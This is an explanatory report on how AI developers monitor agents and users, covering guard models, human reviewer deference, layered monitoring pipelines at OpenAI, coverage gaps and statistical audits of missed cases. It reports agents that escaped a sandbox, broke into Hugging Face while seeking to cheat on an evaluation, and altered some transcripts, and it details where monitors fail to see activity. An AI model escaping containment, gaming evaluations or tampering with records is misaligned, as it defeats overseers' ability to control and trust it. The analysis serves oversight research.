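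The time to a decision has three parts: the wait for a flag, the wait for a reviewer, and the wait for someone to act. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, which is fast enough to find a pattern of sabotage but much too slow to interrupt an attack.

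A sudden increase in flags can make these waits much longer. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers handling 50 a week would need 100 weeks to clear them. That is a worst case, because reviewers can work faster in an emergency. Many flags from one incident would also probably need only one decision, such as stopping the run, once somebody noticed that they were related.

The reviewer may dismiss the case, stop the agent, ban the account or recommend a report to the authorities. The more harm an action would do if it were a mistake, the more evidence the reviewer needs. A developer can restart an agent or restore an account, but can't undo a police visit to an innocent person's home.

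Companies can automate the milder responses. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself if the user seems to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may also pause an account after several such chats.

A company can also stop an activity until a person has reviewed it. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and that some will stay paused until staff can review them manually. A shortage of reviewers then delays the work instead of letting a risk go unreviewed, but few companies would accept that delay for all of their agents.

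### Asking the user

Another way to save reviewers' time is to ask the agent's user whether to allow an action. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a guard model that checks each action an agent proposes and gives one of three verdicts: execute, ask or refuse. They argue that a guard limited to "safe" or "unsafe" confuses whether an action is harmful in itself with whether this user wants it.

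The guard is a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. Its training data comes mostly from agents working on real office software, including a chat server, a password manager and a medical records system, all filled with invented content. Two language models labelled every step using a list of 14 patterns, and the researchers settled disagreements. For example, a payment with no stated amount should prompt a question, and deleting audit records should be refused.

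The guard gives each verdict a probability: $p_E$ for execute, $p_A$ for ask and $p_R$ for refuse. If $p_R$ is the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

The system executes the action if $q_E$ is at least the threshold $\tau$; otherwise, it asks the user. A developer can change $\tau$ without retraining. Among the services the researchers tested separately, the threshold that best balanced errors was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

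Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for execute, 0.25 for ask and 0.35 for refuse, so $q_E$ is 0.62. The guard would ask on the password manager and execute on the ticketing system. This example also shows a weakness of $q_E$, which leaves out $p_R$. If the probabilities were well calibrated, the ticketing agent would go ahead with an action that had a 35% chance of being one that should be refused. The cost rule would send such a case to a person.

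On 1,436 test steps, the guard did much better than general models that had no training for the task:

| Guard | Accuracy | Refused when it should | Asked needlessly | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

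Part of that lead probably comes from familiarity with the researchers' labelling rules. On an email service that they had kept out of training, accuracy was 85.4%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference of about nine of the 198 test steps. Needless questions rose to 16.5% of harmless actions, so a user whose agent took 200 harmless actions in a day would have to answer about 33 needless questions instead of 10.

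The guard can also read a note about the user's preferences, such as wanting to confirm every irreversible change or having already approved routine ones. In cases where adding such a note changed the correct verdict, Safety Sentry was right 87.0% of the time with the note included, and Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56.5% of the time. In a separate test, contradictory or outdated notes lowered the guard's accuracy from 87% to 81%, and it executed 12% of the actions it should have asked about, up from 5.7%.

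Asking the user differs from independent review. The user is the best person to say which of two files with the same name the agent should delete, and an outside reviewer could only guess. But a user who is misusing the agent will approve the harmful action. Even an honest user is the wrong person to ask in some of the cases that Safety Sentry sends to them. For example, one of the 14 patterns covers actions that may exceed the user's authority, and the guard asks that same user to resolve the doubt.

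A developer could send questions about intent to the user and questions about authority or harm to a reviewer. Developers will be tempted to send everything to the user, who answers in seconds and doesn't have to be paid.

### How reviewers miss harmful cases

People tend to agree with the machine whose work they are checking. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment on research decisions by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic. The experimenters secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. The figure alone doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway, but it is high enough to be worrying when a reviewer relies mainly on an AI's account of the case.

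*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a small study of product advertisements, reports a similar result. Five reviewers checked 120 AI-generated video ads and could see findings from AI judges as they worked. When the researchers hid the findings, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes as faulty than a colleague did. With the findings visible, that reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the other reviewers' 64% on the same ads.

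The judge had already flagged 91% of the scenes in which any reviewer found the product wrong. Reviewers could adopt a finding with a single click, so this figure doesn't show that the judge was accurate. The findings may have helped reviewers notice real faults, or reviewers may have copied the judge's mistakes. On the script, reviewers found most of the problems themselves, so they weren't just approving what the judges had listed.

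A reviewer's mistaken agreement with the machine is harder to notice when the machine clears a case than when it flags one. A customer whose account is wrongly banned will probably complain, but nobody complains when a reviewer wrongly accepts a summary that calls the case a likely false alarm. A developer could measure deference by hiding the machine's verdict in a random tenth of cases and checking whether reviewers decide differently, while reviewers keep the machine's help on the rest.

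When a specialist's flags go directly to people, only 1.8% of them are correct, so a reviewer could dismiss every case unread and be right 98% of the time, and a manager who tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice. After the judge has filtered the flags, 45% are correct, so careless dismissal would soon show up in the results. Chen and colleagues cite decades of automation research in which frequent confirmation prompts led people to stop paying attention to alarms. Filtering flags before human review therefore saves time and probably also improves each decision, although the filter discards some harmful cases.

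A judge escalates cases it is unsure about, and it is often unsure because the subject is specialised. A reviewer with general training may know no more about a laboratory protocol than the judge does, and may clear it without understanding it. Something similar already happens with code. Anthropic acknowledges in a system card, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

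Sending cases to experts by subject helps, but it takes staff. If 20 of the 362 daily cases needed a biologist, they would take more than three hours of a biologist's day, and some would arrive at night. Reviewers should also be able to return the verdict "I can't judge this", because otherwise an unsure reviewer has to choose between an accusation and a clearance, and clearance is easier.

Summaries can leave out the evidence a human reviewer needs. Anthropic's pipeline summarises long material recursively, with a model summarising parts of it and then summarising the summaries. If each level kept the decisive detail 95% of the time, three levels would keep it 86% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, the reviewer would read a coherent account of harmless work and have no reason to open the transcript. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review that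 follows them.

Showing reviewers all of an agent's work doesn't ensure that they catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors that had large effects when they were shown a long display of the agent's steps interleaved with summaries.

The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged the interface by speed or reviewers' confidence would have counted it as a success. These were question-answering tasks, not safety reviews, so a trained reviewer might do better, but an agent trying to hide something would make the job harder.

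### Measuring the reviewers

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship project at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how companies test this kind of review. It covers monitoring after an agent has acted, when a reviewer must judge whether flagged activity is concerning and then choose a response. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that their staff construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do.

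The study concludes that outsiders can't tell from the published results how well either pipeline works. Anthropic reports how often monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

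GovAI recommends that companies publish five things:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
- the share of those that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection;
- evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

The last item is worded in the study as a requirement on the attacks themselves, since the other figures mean little without it. The need for separate figures is easy to see in an example. If monitors flag 90% of the synthetic attacks, later filters forward 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they read, then the pipeline catches

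$$0.90 \times 0.60 \times 0.80 = 43\%$$

A company that published only its flag rate would report 90%. Anthropic's filter discards nearly all flags, so its equivalent of the 60% could be high or very low, and the difference is important.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test that runs during ordinary work. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout its agents' activity and count how many get past both monitors and people. American airport security tests screeners this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester already knows. Apollo Research has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one on the human reviewers behind them.

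Adding five planted cases to the 50 that people review each week would be manageable and would give a developer 260 results after a year. With a true miss rate of 10%, the measured rate would usually fall between 6% and 14%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but the results would accumulate too slowly to reveal a sudden one. Cases planted directly in the reviewers' queue test only the reviewers, so the developer would also need to plant some at the start of the pipeline.

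Planting test cases in review queues would make the queues less dull, which could reduce fatigue. But reviewers are more careful when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how well they usually perform. The test also works only if everyone agrees on the right decision about each planted case.

### When the criterion decides the outcome

Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

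OpenAI's monitoring had worked as designed. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explains in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account, which then went to human review. Reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it, because the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

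About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police after a user's chats over several days described scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders of overruling safety staff who wanted to contact the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian. That allegation rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

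A more accurate monitor would not have changed the outcome, whether or not the allegation is true. If it is true, some reviewers thought the case was serious enough and the people above them disagreed. Otherwise, reviewers applied a strict rule and reached the result it required.

OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary writes that the criteria now cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence even if they don't discuss the target, means and timing in ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new criteria.

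That last statement is a judgement made after everyone knew what the user had done. A fairer test would give reviewers a batch of old cases, including this one, with the outcomes hidden, and count how many they referred.

In a letter dated 16 days after the attack, O'Leary says that work on the new criteria began "several months ago". If the criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and might have found this one. The letter doesn't mention any such search. A developer that loosens a criterion should recheck the cases it turned down under the old one, because the monitors have already flagged them and the records exist.

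OpenAI's system for finding banned users who return also missed a second ChatGPT account used by the attacker. OpenAI discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public.

A looser rule will send more innocent people's conversations to the police, and outsiders can't yet tell how many. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for that figure, though it plans regular reports from early 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. To judge either company's criterion, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers declined to refer and how many referrals turned out to be justified.

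## Pipelines in use and how their missed cases are found

Monitors leave a record of each case they flag, so a developer can recheck the ones its reviewers dismissed. To find harmful cases that no monitor flagged, the developer has to search separately. OpenAI has described a layered pipeline for its own agents and several ways to look for cases the pipeline misses.

### OpenAI's pipeline in March and in October

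In March 2026, OpenAI relied on one strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor nearly all of its internal coding agents' traffic. According to Tarre, the model analysed the agents' tool use and internal reasoning after each session ended, then sent suspicious cases to people.

The system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 divides this work among several layers:

1. **Activation probes (layer 0)** read the watched model's activations while it works and escalate activity that looks concerning.
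2. **A model-based reviewer (layer 1)** reads what the probes escalate, along with a sample of what they didn't, and passes on whatever it finds suspicious.
3. **An investigative agent (layer 2)** receives the reviewer's flags. An agent can go and look for further evidence, whereas a simple judge has only the transcript in its prompt.
4. **An automated investigation (layer 3)** takes the cases that are still unresolved and uses more compute on each.
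5. **Human responders** get the remaining alerts and decide whether to stop the activity.

In the March design, every session went to the strongest monitor, so a harmful session was missed only if that monitor misjudged it or did not cover it. The October design can also miss a harmful session if the probes give it a low score. But the probes can raise an alarm while the agent is still working, and the expensive layers have much less to process.

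The layered system still adds considerable compute, which OpenAI puts at about 20%. That figure applies only to the work the system covers, which is the company's riskiest, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the extra compute.

Part of that overhead probably comes from looking for missed cases, since OpenAI sends 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer as an audit. If the reviewer needs about as much compute to check a session as the agent needed to produce it, auditing 5% of sessions would use about 5% of the agents' compute, a quarter of the whole overhead. A smaller reviewer would use less compute, but OpenAI's tests suggest it would also catch much less.

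### Tests on recorded incidents

When OpenAI ran its monitoring on recorded incidents, it flagged 79.6% as urgent and about another 10% for less urgent investigation, leaving about 10% unflagged. When an agent is about to do something irreversible, the difference between an urgent flag and a less urgent one matters nearly as much as the difference between a flag and none.

OpenAI also compared three reviewer models of increasing strength, which caught 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% of the incidents. Some of the gap may come from the prompt, which OpenAI had tuned for the strongest model. In the BELLS-O tests, changing the prompt moved the accuracy of two models by eight to ten percentage points. An effect of that size could explain much of the 16-point gap between the two best reviewers, but hardly the 59-point gap between the weakest and the strongest. A developer who wants to save compute with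 a weaker reviewer should at least tune a prompt for it before deciding.

The headline rate for urgent flags is the same as the strongest reviewer's rate, 79.6%, so it seems to measure that reviewer alone. The whole pipeline's rate would be lower if the probes failed to escalate some of these incidents, and lower still if a later layer or a person wrongly cleared some.

Recorded incidents also include only those that somebody noticed. Suppose that for every 100 recorded incidents, another 50 went unnoticed, and that the reviewer would flag only 20% of those. It would then catch about 90 of 150, or 60%, while its score on the recorded incidents stayed at 79.6%. The unnoticed incidents are likely to be harder to detect, since whatever hid them from staff and earlier monitors may also hide them from the new reviewer.

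Simulated attacks can fill some of this gap because their designers can include harms that have not yet happened. OpenAI uses them alongside the recorded incidents and also has people attack the monitoring system directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the monitoring of internal agents alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour. These methods can reveal weaknesses that ordinary traffic has not yet exposed, but none of them measures how many harmful cases the pipeline missed in a given week.

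### Replaying the Hugging Face breach

The best-documented incident available for such a test is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI agents. According to Goodfire, the agents were doing reconnaissance to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation, and were not after money or intellectual property.

OpenAI replayed the incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. The company had estimated that its monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Together, these figures imply that the agents spent more than a day outside the sandbox before they broke into Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken another half hour to decide whether the alert was false, they would have had plenty of time to stop the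 agents.

That conclusion assumes that staff would have acted on the alert. A replay only tests whether an alert goes out, and in June responders received one and dismissed it. The replay also doesn't test how often the same settings would page staff about harmless work, so a monitor that paged them every half hour would pass too.

The probes are harder to replay than the reviewer because a reviewer needs only the transcript, while a probe needs the model's activations. The developer must have saved those activations or must regenerate them by running the model over the old text. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the breach, could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told METR its own researchers couldn't either. Unless OpenAI had saved the activations or has since restored access, nobody can determine what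 a probe on that model would have shown.

Henry notes that METR found agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the changes it found were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Replaying an altered transcript tests the monitor on a slightly different incident from the one that took place.

Someone also has to establish what happened and when, so that the alert can be compared with it. For this breach, the evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this evidence and still doubted whether the models were describing the agents' actions truthfully. Few incidents will justify that expense, so a library of replays will mostly contain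 incidents that are either large or simple.

### A failure of coverage

In the real event, no monitor was running in the environment the agents escaped from, so their actions never got a score at all.

Henry describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany said the breach had disproven containment and monitoring. Henry replies that monitoring can't have failed, because nobody had tried it in this case. This is right about the monitor's accuracy, since the breach gives no evidence about it, but a monitor's reliability also depends on whether it is switched on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring as successive layers of defence. In July the sandbox failed with no monitoring behind it, so that evaluation had fewer layers of defence than it appeared to have.

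The gap extended beyond one evaluation. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. They also found that the monitor did not cover reinforcement-learning runs when their review began on 21 July. OpenAI's March system could therefore read nearly all internal coding traffic while other agents' traffic went unread. A coverage figure is of little use unless the developer states which traffic the total includes.

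OpenAI later stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it hardened and tested its research systems. Stopping unmonitored work is expensive, but it is one of the few remedies that don't depend on recognising harm.

To find a coverage gap, a developer needs an independent record of activity to compare with the monitors' logs, such as a record of which jobs used the company's processors. If that record shows 10,000 agent runs in a week and the monitors have logs for 9,200, staff know that 800 runs went unread, though not what happened in them. An audit that samples only from the monitors' logs cannot select any of those 800 runs.

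### How a random audit estimates the misses

The most direct way to find harmful cases that the monitors read but did not flag is to examine a random sample of the unflagged traffic more carefully. OpenAI does this by sending 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer. Because the sample is random, a harmful case with a very low score is as likely to be included as any other unflagged case.

The service from the first section shows what such an audit can find. When 40 of its 200 daily harmful conversations were of an unfamiliar kind, its specialist missed 48 and left 989,850 conversations unflagged. A 5% sample contains about 49,500 of these, including on average

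$$0.05 \times 48 = 2.4$$

of the misses. A perfect reviewer would find all the misses in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none is

$$0.95^{48} \approx 8.5\%,$$

so about one day in eleven would look spotless.

To estimate the total, the developer divides the number found, $k$, by the share sampled, $q$:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{k}{q}$$

With a 5% sample, each miss found stands for 20. The estimate is right on average but varies a lot from day to day:

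| Misses found in a day | Estimated total | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 20 | 22% |
| 2 | 40 | 27% |
| 3 | 60 | 21% |
| 4 | 80 | 13% |
| 5 or more | 100 or more | 9% |

A month of audits gives a much more precise estimate. In 30 days the reviewer would find about 72 misses, and the estimate would usually fall between 37 and 59 misses a day. Adding the estimate of 48 to the 152 harmful conversations the specialist flags each day gives a total of 200 and a recall of 76%. The developer would learn that the 90% recall measured on the test set was wrong, without knowing beforehand what the unfamiliar conversations were about.

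A day with no findings also gives some information, though less than it might seem to. If harm occurs at a rate $p$ and a sample of $n$ conversations contains none, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

On its Alignment Research Blog, OpenAI applies the same reasoning to 100,000 WildChat conversations. One event in that sample is a rate of 0.001%, but the true rate must be about 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In the imagined service, an audit that found nothing would still be compatible with about 60 misses that day.

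Developers can also use WildChat to look for rare behaviour without reading private conversations. OpenAI found that rates of undesirable model behaviour on WildChat predicted the rates in its production traffic surprisingly well, across categories whose frequencies differed by up to a factor of 10,000. A developer could therefore use such a public sample to estimate how often a known problem will occur. It is less suited to finding new misuse, since people planning a crime may not be well represented in a public dataset.

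### Who reads the sample

No company could have people review a 5% sample like this one. At ten minutes each, 49,500 conversations a day would take about 8,250 hours to review, which would require more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Sending the sample to the next automated layer makes the audit possible, but in the imagined service that layer, the judge, would then read nearly 60,000 conversations a day instead of about 10,000.

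The judge's false alarms also add to the reviewers' work. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the sample, reviewers would receive about 50 harmless conversations for every two real misses. At ten minutes each, these would take about nine hours a day to review, which a large service could staff. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the judge would raise nearly 1,000 false alarms, and the audit would need more reviewers than the rest of the pipeline.

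The second pile worth auditing is much smaller and contains the cases that the specialist flagged and the judge cleared. If the judge clears 15 harmful conversations a day along with about 9,800 harmless ones, one in 650 of the cleared conversations is a miss, compared with one in 20,600 of those the specialist left unflagged. An hour of auditing therefore finds about 30 times as many misses in the cleared pile as in the unflagged one. But the cleared pile contains only 15 of the day's 63 misses, so a developer who audited only that pile would have no estimate of the other 48.

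### When the auditor has the same blind spot

The estimate so far assumes a perfect reviewer. If the auditor recognises only a share $a$ of the misses it reads, the developer has to correct for that:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{k}{q\,a}$$

An auditor with 90% recall would find about 2.2 misses a day instead of 2.4, and dividing by $0.05 \times 0.9$ brings the estimate back to 48. But the developer usually measured the 90% on familiar cases, and recall may differ on the unfamiliar ones the audit is meant to find.

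Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the 16 familiar misses but none of the 32 unfamiliar ones. It finds about 0.7 a day, and the corrected estimate is 16. The developer adds those to the 152 flagged conversations and calculates a recall of

$$\frac{152}{152 + 16} \approx 90\%.$$

This is the figure from the original test set. The audit appears to confirm it, although the true recall is 76%.

If the auditor shared the specialist's blind spot completely, it would find nothing on any day. Even if it read all 989,850 conversations, $a$ and $k$ would both be zero. The rule that finding nothing in $n$ conversations means a rate below $3/n$ assumes that the auditor would recognise the harm. Here it would not, so the audit would yield a very low upper limit that was wrong.

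A chain of audits gives some protection. If OpenAI's 5% applies separately at each layer, a session that both the probes and the reviewer classify as harmless still has a 0.25% chance of reaching the investigative agent. With 48 such misses a day, about one would reach the agent every eight days. The agent might catch it by checking facts outside the transcript, such as whether a server that the session connected to belonged to the company. This is slow, but an audit by the reviewer alone would never find these misses.

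A developer can also send a small part of the sample directly to human experts. If a chemist and a security specialist each read 50 conversations a day, they would find a miss in this service only about once every seven months. Experts find misses much more often if the sample comes from their own subject. If 2% of unflagged traffic concerned chemistry and included 20 of the misses, about one in 1,000 of those chemistry conversations would be a miss, and a chemist who read 50 a day would find one roughly every 20 days.

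### Disagreement without an answer key

Auditors can learn something from a disagreement between two monitors without knowing which one is wrong. Full agreement tells them nothing, because both monitors may be right about everything or wrong about everything. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, turns this asymmetry into an alarm that works without any correct labels:

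1. The developer sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on each type of case.
2. The judges label the same set of cases, and the developer counts how many each judge put under each label.
3. A program goes through every possible answer key and checks whether all the judges could have reached the minimum.
4. If no answer key allows it, the alarm goes off.

For example, two judges read the same 1,000 transcripts. Judge A flags 50 and judge B flags 300. The developer requires both to be right about at least 90% of the harmful transcripts and 90% of the harmless ones. Let $H$ be the unknown number of harmful transcripts. Judge A must have flagged at least $0.9H$ of them, so

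$$0.9H \le 50, \quad \text{and } H \le 55.$$

Judge B can have flagged at most all $H$ harmful transcripts and 10% of the rest:

$$300 \le H + 0.1\,(1{,}000 - H), \quad \text{so } H \ge 223.$$

No value of $H$ satisfies both conditions, so at least one judge is below the standard, whatever the truth about the transcripts. The alarm does not identify which judge.

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the method on judges that compare pairs of answers written by language models. On 25 pairs, GPT-4 declared three ties, while a vote among the dataset's creators gave ten, so the two must have disagreed on at least seven pairs. If eight pairs were truly ties, GPT-4 recognised at most three of them.

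The alarm suits a judge that has broken down, for instance after an update that makes it flag almost everything, but it is much less sensitive to missed cases of rare harm. In the imagined service, one monitor might flag 152 harmful conversations and another all 200, each with 9,998 false alarms, for totals of 10,150 and 10,198. If the developer requires at least 90% recall and at most a 1% FPR, both totals are consistent with 200 harmful conversations and two monitors that meet the standard. The alarm does not go off, even though the first monitor's recall is 76%, because its 48 misses are few compared with the false alarms the standard allows.

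Comparing the verdicts case by case gives more information than comparing totals. A reviewer can read the conversations that only one monitor flagged and confirm which are harmful. The developer can then estimate how many both monitors missed by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the monitors catch $n_1$ and $n_2$ harmful cases, and $m$ of those are the same, the estimated total is

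$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}.$$

The reasoning is that if monitor 2 catches 90% of what monitor 1 caught, it probably catches 90% of all harmful cases. This is true only if the monitors' errors are independent. The estimate can be badly wrong when they aren't, as it is for the 1,100 harmful requests in BELLS-O. Qwen3Guard caught 1,044 of them and gpt-oss-120b caught about 1,028, with 1,005 in common. From these counts, the formula gives an estimated total of 1,068 harmful requests. Since the two monitors together caught 1,067, the developer would conclude that both had missed only one request, when the actual number was 33.

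Disagreement between monitors is therefore better for finding individual misses than for counting them. Its value depends on how much the second monitor differs from the first. A new kind of monitor can expose a great deal. For example, Claude's self-assessments revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

### Searching where misses are likely

Nearly all the conversations reviewed in a random audit are harmless. Targeted sampling instead uses a model to choose conversations more likely to contain a miss. OpenAI's LASER method ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively") combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating.

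An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. A logistic classifier scores those numbers as a linear probe scores activations, so it can get through millions of texts with very little compute. A reasoning model is slow but judges each text better. A recursive search with these parts would work roughly like this:

1. The reasoning model labels a small sample of conversations.
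2. The classifier learns from those labels and scores all the other conversations.
3. The reasoning model labels a new sample, taken mostly from the highest scores.
4. The classifier learns from the larger set of labels, and the search repeats.

Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged conversations contain half of the day's 48 misses. An auditor who reads those 9,900 conversations finds 24 misses, ten times as many as a random 5% sample would contain on average. But the auditor cannot tell whether the remaining 980,000 conversations contain 24 more misses or 2,400.

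A developer can get an estimate by adding a random sample of the rest. Here the auditor reads the whole top 1% and a random 1% of everything below it. Each miss in the random part stands for 100:

$$\hat{M} = k_{\text{top}} + \frac{k_{\text{rest}}}{0.01}$$

| Daily audit by a perfect reviewer | Conversations read | Misses found on average | Typical error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
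| Random 5% | 49,500 | 2.4 | ±30 |
| Top 1%, plus a random 1% of the rest | 19,700 | 24 | ±49 |

The mixed audit finds ten times as many misses as the random audit with 40% of the reading, but its estimate of the total is less precise. It is the better choice for retraining a specialist, since 24 examples a day would soon make a useful training set. Reporting the pipeline's recall to an outside evaluator requires a good estimate, so the random audit is better for that.

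Targeted sampling is also less likely to find new kinds of harm. The classifier learns from harms that the reasoning model has already recognised, so it tends to give high scores to similar conversations. If the first sample contains no example of a new kind of harm, the classifier has not been trained to score that harm highly, and later rounds keep sampling the same kinds of conversation. In the mixed audit above, the random part finds only about one miss every four days, but it is worth keeping because those misses are the most likely to add new kinds of harm to the classifier's training data.
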